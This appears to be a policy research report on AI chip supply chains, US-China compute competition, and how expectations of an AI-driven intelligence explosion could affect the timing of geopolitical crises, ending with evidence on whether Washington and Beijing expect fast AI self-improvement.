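# Compute Access, Great-Power Competition and the Timing of Crises When AI Improves Itself

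## What is compute, and who controls it?

Compute is the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centres. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, already compete for those chips, and most of the best ones come from Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own. The competition would intensify if leaders in Washington or Beijing came to expect AI self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. More chips this year would then mean better AI next year, and better AI would speed up the research again. A government that believed this might try to seize compute, destroy or block a rival's, build more of its own, or negotiate. How dangerous each choice is depends first on physical facts, such as who can make AI chips and where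 the finished chips are.

### What the chips do

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers rate its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents to make them comparable. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of an H100, a chip that the American designer Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

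By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. One chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven. All AI data centres together had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

Developers use this hardware for training, inference and research. Training is the long computation that turns data into a finished model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Research consists mostly of experiments, many of them small runs that test an idea before anyone commits to a large one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research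 and training combined. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs.

AI systems that did research would therefore use compute in two ways. Some chips would run the AI researchers, which is inference, and others would run the experiments they proposed. Much of the hardware can do either job, but some is more specialized. The Chinese company Huawei, for instance, designed one version of its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, for a single stage of inference. A developer that wanted faster research could move chips away from serving customers without waiting for new ones to be delivered, and a large developer has many chips. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about seventeen times as many as two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous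 training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### From a design to a data centre

To make a chip, Nvidia's engineers first describe what the circuit should do, then use design software to turn the description into a physical layout. Cadence and Synopsys, both American, are among the main suppliers of that software. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). Successive generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU, went into service between 15 and 27 months apart. The American companies Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer.

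Nvidia has no chip factory of its own. It sends each finished layout to a fabrication plant, or fab, where the layout is made into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through each mask onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the resulting pattern into the material underneath, and the fab repeats the process for each layer. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Export controls keep these machines out of China. Epoch AI expects that China will probably not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep the chips made by its leading foundry, SMIC, well behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

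The fab almost always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Fabrication takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust can ruin the product, so a chipmaker's profits depend on the share of working chips it gets from each wafer. Experience and volume raise that share, and latecomers have found it very hard to catch up. *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* (Toews, 2023) recounts how GlobalFoundries, backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, set out to challenge TSMC in 2009, spent billions, and gave up on leading-edge chips in 2018.

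A processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. The data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. HBM has become the most expensive component, accounting for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The memory then goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Even chips from American fabs travel to Taiwan for this step, as The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* reports.

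In the last step, assembly, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Taiwan's economics ministry claims that Taiwanese firms ship over 90% of the world's AI servers, a 2024 figure that Chuang and Ke report in *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA*. These firms may assemble their servers abroad, so the figure doesn't measure production in Taiwan. In September 2026 an analyst at a Taiwanese industry institute told the news agency Focus Taiwan that the share made on the island may fall as firms expand overseas, but that he expected production of the more valuable circuit boards to stay. Once delivered, the servers need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity to run.

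The length of recent shortages suggests how long it takes to expand each part of this chain. Packaging limited production from late 2024 to early 2025, and the shortage eased as TSMC added capacity during 2025. Memory then became the constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out. Processor wafers were easier to get, because the four big American designers were using only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone and laptop makers for more. A government that needed chips quickly could presumably order manufacturers to give AI processors priority for those wafers. But it would soon run short of memory, and a new memory plant takes longer than a few months to build. Production can be stopped far more quickly than it can be expanded, because losing any one step stops the rest.

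### Who has the stock and who gets the flow

The compute stock is what data centres have already installed, and the compute flow is what manufacturers add each month or year. Estimates of both differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips to the country where they ended up, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* identifies the companies that bought them. For the flow, the nearest thing to a national comparison is Epoch AI's estimate of what Nvidia and Huawei will each produce in 2026.

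| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, by the country where chips delivered since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
| Stock, by owner at the end of 2025 | 71% in the hands of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | just over 5% in the hands of Chinese companies |
| Flow, by designer, in 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents |

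Everyone else shares the remaining 18% or so in the first row. The Chinese figures are the least certain because smuggling is hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Even if the figures were off by a few percentage points either way, the United States would still have several times as much compute as China.

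A chip's owner, location and user can all be in different countries. An American company's data centre in Japan counts as American by ownership and Japanese by location, and a customer in a third country may be renting it over the internet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own map of large AI systems, many of which are open to remote users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI were together using about 6 million H100-equivalents, according to the sum of Epoch AI's middle estimates. That is roughly a third of the world's capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million. The American government would therefore have a large reserve to redirect to the country's best laboratories in an emergency. Most of that reserve is already in the United States and held by a few companies.

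New production is even more lopsided than the existing stock. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6% at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range. Much of that output depends on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. With Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These figures compare two companies' production, not two countries' supply, since Nvidia sells all over the world and some of its chips reach China. America also has sources other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records shipments of Google's TPUs totalling 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make in the whole year.

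If Nvidia's 23 million and Stanford's 17.1 million are on the same scale, one company is adding more compute in a single year than the whole world had when Stanford made its estimate. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. While that lasts, chips that a state captures or destroys today will fairly soon be a small part of the total, so control of the flow of new chips is worth more than control of any particular stock. If the flow stopped, the installed chips would be the only ones available. They would also stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found that developers have kept training frontier models with a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release.

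### Where chips are made and where they run

Taiwan's lead is in contract manufacturing, the making of chips to other companies' designs, and it is greatest for the most advanced chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts the island's share of the whole contract market, including older kinds of chip, at over 78%. It also notes that South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory and that China is expanding aggressively in the older kinds of chip. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but independent estimates also show a large lead. The usual figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips of all kinds is more than 90%, and Epoch AI says nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, primarily from its plants in Taiwan.

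Most finished chips leave the place where they are made. The largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

An attacker could therefore target either the fabs or the data centres. The fabs are close together in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and an attack on them would cut the supply of new chips to nearly everyone while leaving installed chips running. Most installed chips are in data centres at many sites in the United States, and a strike on any of these would be an attack on American territory. China's data centres are fewer and weaker, but they are also on the territory of a nuclear power.

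The United States and China also have different dependencies. American AI companies need Taiwan for almost every new chip. Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house chip. Chinese regulators are considering barring Chinese companies from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries. But China would still be vulnerable to a stoppage, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States once one traces ordinary chips through the rest of the economy. China also controls a chokepoint further up the supply chain, in gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, and has already restricted their export, according to RIETI's *AI Supply Chains*.

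### What leaders might expect compute to bring

AI self-improvement comes in degrees. An AI system that writes code for human researchers is a mild case. In the most extreme case, AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments and train their own successors with no people involved. An intelligence explosion is a phase in which each improvement speeds up the next and capabilities rise much faster than before. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence far exceeds them. A person can expect AGI without expecting an explosion, for example because they think a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the research.

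A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Superintelligence might not confer one, since a rival whose nuclear weapons survived could still refuse to give in. What leaders believe about this may affect the risk of war more than the truth does, because they have to decide before anyone knows. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a serious chance of war, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A quarrel over chip licences becomes a crisis only if leaders start to think that it could end in fighting.

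A state that expects compute to determine its future has four broad strategies. It can seize compute for its own use, most obviously by capturing Taiwan's fabs. It can deny compute to a rival, by means ranging from export controls to blockade, sabotage and missile strikes on data centres. It can build new fabs, power stations and data centres on safe ground at home. Or it can negotiate agreements to limit, share or inspect compute. Governments can combine these strategies, as Washington already does. It restricts chip sales to China, uses subsidies and tariffs to get chipmakers to build in America, and has agreed to talk to Beijing about AI.

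## How does self-improving AI change what compute is worth, and when?

All four strategies take time, and AI self-improvement could leave much less of it. Chips due in two years are valuable to a government that expects steady progress but nearly useless to one that expects the contest to end within six months. So the value of compute depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens and, if it does, how fast it goes and how long it lasts.

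### The condition for acceleration

In the feedback loop, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ only thousands. AI systems have not reached that level yet. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But by Anthropic's own measure, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

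A larger workforce may not be enough to speed up AI progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI progress will accelerate only if each gain in research capacity more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next discovery.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common way to model this balance. Let C be the compute that does research and A the efficiency of the software, so that the AI workforce is C × A. Then:

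growth rate of A is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even when AI systems do all the work. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer.

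Researchers often report the ratio of λ to β, called the returns to research. A ratio above 1 means acceleration. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If AI systems did all the research, the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. However, the data behind these values are limited, and an earlier estimate by Davidson and Houlden ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, which would allow progress either to slow down or to accelerate sharply.

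AI systems do only part of the research today, so whether the self-improvement loop can already sustain itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to answer it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI systems. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, because 15% more research effort yields roughly 15% more software efficiency, which yields roughly one more point and starts the next round.

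Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, based on a fourfold rise in productivity, self-reported by Anthropic's engineers, and a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be lower, but they also think it has been increasing. The 15% threshold assumes returns to research of exactly 1. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already be sustaining itself, provided that the two papers measure research effort in the same way. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore too small to be reassuring.

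Better data would help, but the companies hold most of it. Ord also argues that no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak returns now may be followed by strong ones later, or strong returns by weak ones. A government waiting for proof that an explosion had started might never get it.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI research needs chips to test ideas. Millions of AI systems doing research with no more hardware than before might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software improvements alone could drive an intelligence explosion. The reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas, design smaller tests and learn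 more from each one.

Which side is right depends on how easily labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity of substitution using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can largely make up for missing compute with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, the company needs both, and whichever is scarcer limits its progress.

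Over those years computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. But the models also grew, which made near-full-size experiments increasingly expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. If so, an explosion without new chips would require ideas to get easier to find as knowledge accumulates. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

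Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company in every year used one unit of compute for research for every three it used for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version of the model, this implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that, in the same year, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but a discrepancy this large shows how little outsiders know about how companies divide their compute.

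The main question is whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that AI systems might learn to do it better. But Gundlach and colleagues, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, 2.5 times a year against 1.5. Some improvements may therefore appear only at a scale that requires a great deal of hardware. Theory has not settled this question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model published in October, holds the physical stock of compute fixed and leaves bottlenecks in experiments and training to future research.

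Whoever is right, more compute means faster research. In Ord's equation, ten times as much compute gives about four times the pace if λ is 0.6, and twice the pace if λ is 0.3. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so if their software were equally good and λ were 0.6, it could do AI research about three times as fast. That assumes it could pool all its chips, which are now spread across many companies and mostly used for other work.

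The dispute matters more for how an intelligence explosion would unfold. If software alone can sustain it, progress can accelerate on the chips already installed. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI can improve only about as fast as new hardware arrives, so a state that controls the supply of chips also controls the pace of improvement.

### Three explosions at three speeds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it also designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the third, robots build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well. Each loop has a built-in delay that roughly limits how fast the resulting intelligence explosion can go.

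| | Software only | Software and chip technology | Full stack, including chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | about 3 months to train a new model | many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of new chips | years to build new fabs |
| Chance that progress accelerates | about 50% | about 75% | about 90% |
| Who controls it | owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | the same owners, with influence for chipmaking countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | the same groups, plus countries with a strong industrial base, including China and the Gulf states |

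The percentages are the three writers' rough judgements and apply only once AI has fully automated the work in question. They also leave out regulation and conflict. Leaving out conflict matters a great deal here, because a war over Taiwan would interrupt the second and third kinds of explosion more than the first.

The three could also follow one another. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues call bumpy, software improves rapidly until it is about a thousand times as efficient, and then further gains become harder to find. Progress after that depends on better chips and more factories, which come slowly at first. Their gradual scenario has no sudden phase, and AI progress at first continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024.

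Ord shows why the delays matter so much. He calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time. In the usual equations, a strong enough loop sends capabilities towards infinity by a fixed date, but this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Since some work will always take a minimum amount of time, he expects an explosion to speed up for a while, settle at a high but steady growth rate, and finally level off. Training runs are the most obvious limit. If each generation of AI needed a three-month run, there could be only four generations a year, however capable the AI researchers were.

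Developers can get around this by improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs themselves. Davidson and colleagues think progress could conceivably become a hundred times as fast as in recent years eventually, but they consider a jump to superintelligence within hours or days very unlikely. They note that even with aggressive assumptions, one well-known model gives a transition lasting months. Ord adds that research could become dangerously fast without an explosion in the mathematical sense, since a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

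A software explosion might therefore last from a few months to several years. Delays in chip supply span about the same range, so leaders' choice between the existing stock of chips and new supply depends on how long they expect the explosion to last.

### When new chips arrive too late

Suppose an intelligence explosion lasts D months and a new source of chips starts delivering L months after the explosion begins. The new chips contribute for the last D − L months if L is less than D, and otherwise contribute nothing. A production line that needs 12 months to deliver is useless in a nine-month explosion. In an 18-month explosion it helps for only the last six months, but those months would be valuable because the most capable AI systems would be using the chips.

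Chips already in a data centre can be used almost immediately, since their owner only has to reassign them to research. Existing factories also keep delivering new chips during the explosion. Measurements by You and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggest that the world's total computing power has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, which means it doubles every seven months. At that rate, about a quarter of the compute in use at the end of a three-month explosion would be new, compared with about 70% after 12 months. The existing stock of chips therefore matters more than new deliveries unless the explosion lasts longer than about seven months.

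The same arithmetic applies to denying chips to a rival. Suppose the rival's stock would triple every year, and a blockade, embargo or attack stops all new deliveries at once. If the rival has no undelivered chips in storage, smuggles none in, and loses none to wear, then after t months it has 3^(−t/12) of the compute it had planned to have by then.

| Planned growth of the rival's stock | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
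|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times a year | 76% | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 4 times a year | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

A complete cut-off would thus leave the rival with about 76% of its planned compute after three months, but only a third after a year. Research would slow proportionally less than compute fell. With λ at 0.6 and the same software, a rival with 76% of its planned compute would work at about 85% of the planned pace. Smuggling and hidden reserves would further reduce the effect.

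Tripling each year is close to the measured growth in compute worldwide. It is too low for OpenAI, whose compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. It is probably too high for China unless imports are large. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add less than half that. If China's stock grew by only 45% a year, even a full year's cut-off would leave it with about 69% of what it had planned. To have even that effect, the cut-off would also have to stop Huawei's factories, which an embargo on finished chips could not do.

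Once a short intelligence explosion had begun, only destroying installed chips or disabling data centres through sabotage could make a large difference, because these kinds of denial take compute away immediately.

For a government that expects a very fast explosion, most strategies therefore make sense only before it starts. New fabs, captured fabs and export controls take a year or more to change the balance, so a government that had not begun in time would do better to make the most of the chips it had. Negotiation also has to start early, because officials would need time to agree on limits and set up inspections. A slow explosion leaves time to use every strategy and correct mistakes. A government could tighten export controls, watch the result, build fabs at home and keep negotiating.

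Nobody can be sure when an intelligence explosion will start, so leaders who act beforehand are relying on a forecast that may be wrong. Whether they would go to war on that basis depends on much more than chip deliveries. But the calculation suggests that if leaders expect a fast explosion, the pressure to act would be greatest before AI self-improvement takes off, when its effects may still look modest. If they expect a slow one, the pressure could peak at any point in the years after takeoff.

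### How long would a lead last?

The pressure to act early also depends on whether a state that falls behind could catch up later. If it could, it would have less reason to take risks now. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cunningham and colleagues also think small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. Both arguments are theoretical, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

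At today's pace, a follower four months behind the leader lacks four months of ordinary progress. If the leader starts to move ten times as fast, the same four-month lag amounts to more than three years of ordinary progress, and for those four months the follower faces a far more capable opponent.

Ord expects the leader's progress to level off eventually. A follower on the same path would then catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop it, for example by disabling its data centres or weapons. A follower with fewer chips might also level off lower, since Ord counts hardware among the possible limits on AI capability.

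Followers can catch up by hiring people who know how the leader's systems work, reading what the leader publishes, or training their own models on the answers that the leader's model gives to the public. They can also steal the model, a file of numbers that anyone with enough chips can run. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve some balance of power, and they cite an estimate by Edwards and Emberson from May 2026 that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who believe that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

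The four-month gap may be a poor guide to an explosion, however, because it describes ordinary progress and compares only public models. Chan and colleagues note that developers first use their research systems internally. During an explosion, a company might keep its best model to itself for months, and a follower that learned from public products would then be copying a model long out of date.

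Theft avoids that problem, but a stolen model quickly becomes outdated. If the leader is moving at ten times today's pace, a copy taken a month ago is behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. Theft of a model also doesn't provide the hardware to run it. On the assumptions used above, the United States could do research about three times as fast as China even if both had identical models. China would need to keep stealing to keep up, so one well-placed spy or an undetected breach would be worth more than a single large theft.

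Software can also outweigh hardware. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that software efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year. At the lower rate, and assuming that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling compute, America's sevenfold advantage in chips is worth about 21 months of software progress at today's pace. At ten times that pace, it is worth only about two months, so a rival with a seventh of the chips could draw level if its software were two months ahead. In a fast explosion, then, the American lead in chips would not protect against starting late. The larger stock is still a great advantage, because its owner is likely to improve its software sooner and faster.

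The kind of explosion also matters. In the bumpy scenario, the United States might lead the software phase but then have to wait for factories, power stations and robots to be built. Davidson and colleagues expect this industrial phase to favour countries that can expand industry quickly, including China. A Chinese government that foresaw this would have less reason to fear falling behind in software, provided the United States did not use its lead to act against China during the wait.

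AI may also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that depends on the physical world. A country could then gain an enormous lead in cyber operations but hardly any in building missiles or submarines. Its rivals would have good reason to worry about their networks, but they would still have their armed forces and time to respond.

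## Do governments expect fast AI self-improvement?

By late 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had published a plan that assumed an intelligence explosion was near. American leaders often say they must beat China at AI, but their orders mainly concern deploying today's systems. Chinese leaders have focused mostly on spreading AI through the economy. But interest in faster scenarios is growing. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion".

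### What words, money and secrets can prove

Public statements are easy to find but are the weakest evidence of what a government expects. A president may talk up an AI race to win support for deregulation, and a minister may play one down to avoid provoking a rival. Statements do show which ideas a government knows about and lets its officials repeat. This gives them some value as evidence in China, where editors check party and military publications against the official line.

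Budgets are better evidence, because money spent on data centres can't be spent on anything else. But the same data centre can serve customers or run AI researchers, so a large budget may only reflect expected sales. It would be stronger evidence if a developer gave up revenue to move chips from customers to research, or if a government paid it to do so. Outsiders might not notice this, since companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

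What governments privately believe matters most for the risk of war, but there is almost no direct evidence of it because intelligence assessments and records of leaders' meetings are secret. Outsiders can only infer it from what governments do. A government that expected AI to improve itself quickly would have to act early, for example by gathering chips, hiding its research and refusing to sell hardware to its rival. A government that does none of this probably doesn't hold the belief strongly, although it may instead be divided or lack the means to act.

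### What Washington has said and ordered

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest American call for a race. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, in secret and with government money. The commissioners evidently thought AGI was close and important enough to justify something similar. But they advise Congress and control no budget, so their report shows only that the idea had reached official Washington.

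President Trump's own orders are less dramatic. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its instructions are mostly about adopting AI, although he also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which sounds like a decisive strategic advantage. Agencies must buy the newest commercial models faster and from several suppliers, and make sure that no company can switch those models off. Officials had 90 days to write a roadmap for the computing that national security agencies need, including new secure facilities if Congress funds them. Trump also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, from chips to applications.

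The memorandum's public text never mentions AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement. A president who expected an intelligence explosion within a year or two would probably have asked for more than a roadmap for the agencies' own computers. But the memorandum called for a classified annex by early September, and outsiders can't tell what is in it.

In the same week, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them (law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two directives as a turn towards caution after the administration had left companies fairly free. But the order deals largely with cybersecurity, and a government can worry about AI hackers without expecting AI to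 improve itself.

Trump's remarks in September were more competitive. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Both statements could reflect a belief that AGI will decide the future, or just the ordinary view that AI is an important industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* points out that he has adopted "superintelligence" as another word for AI in general, so when he said in November that superintelligence "may be too super", he may not have meant machines far beyond human ability.

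David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Single months would matter that much only if something decisive were close, so the remark is some evidence that he expects fast progress. But he may also have made it because it helps the case against regulation.

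The administration's decisions on chip exports to China are more informative than any of these slogans. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Commercial lobbying or trade bargaining might also explain the sales, but a government convinced that the next year would settle the contest would probably not allow them for either reason.

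### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's State Council published its "AI+" plan in August 2025. According to *America Puts AI on Trial, China Sends It to Work*, from the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the plan's targets are 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, 90% by 2030, and a full "AI economy and society" by 2035. The plan covers six areas, and Cowhig (2026) notes in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that the science area includes automated research and development. Chinese planners want AI to do research, but they list it alongside farming, manufacturing and services. Setting adoption targets five years ahead makes most sense if the government expects AI to improve gradually.

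Xi Jinping's speeches suggest the same. He has chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI and calls its development a strategic question, as Yu (2026) writes in *Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and Competitive Landscape*. He reportedly told senior officials in early 2026 that AI was a change on the scale of the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to transform the economy.

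His minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave a much darker account in September 2026. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen was concerned mainly with political control, foreign threats and rivalry. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new dangers to China's networks. He also argued that the side with better algorithms for finding targets could seize the initiative on the battlefield. These fears concern what an enemy could do with AI now or soon, and a government could hold all of them without expecting an intelligence explosion.

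Chinese companies are spending heavily, but much less than American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes to Goldman Sachs a 2026 forecast of about $764 billion in spending by five American companies and $102 billion by China's major ones. These second-hand figures put American spending at more than seven times the Chinese level. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has since planned to spend up to $70 billion, and Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier.

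Companies could budget this much without believing in self-improving AI. The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao handles each day nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and a company growing that fast needs more chips whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The American figures are also company budgets, so the same caution applies to them.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

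Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or actions to suggest that it is racing. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. Some of them work for technology companies that benefit from that story.

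Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, disagrees. He argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. Part of the dispute is over how to translate the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The English translator of a Chinese military article that clearly uses the first meaning says most of Johnson's evidence fits the second better.

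Rong and Hu (2025) published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. They argued that AGI would be far more disruptive than earlier military technology, partly because it would speed up scientific progress. They also argued that AGI would favour attackers so strongly that the best defence might be to strike first, and urged the armed forces to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". They doubted that humans could control such systems.

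Both men work at China's National Defense University, which trains the military's senior commanders, and Hu designed the military's first large computer war-gaming system. So people close to the top of the armed forces had thought about the subject by January 2025. But the article is an essay in a discussion column, full of open questions, and the translator found no follow-up. Chinese military writing has since focused on practical matters such as procurement and using existing models.

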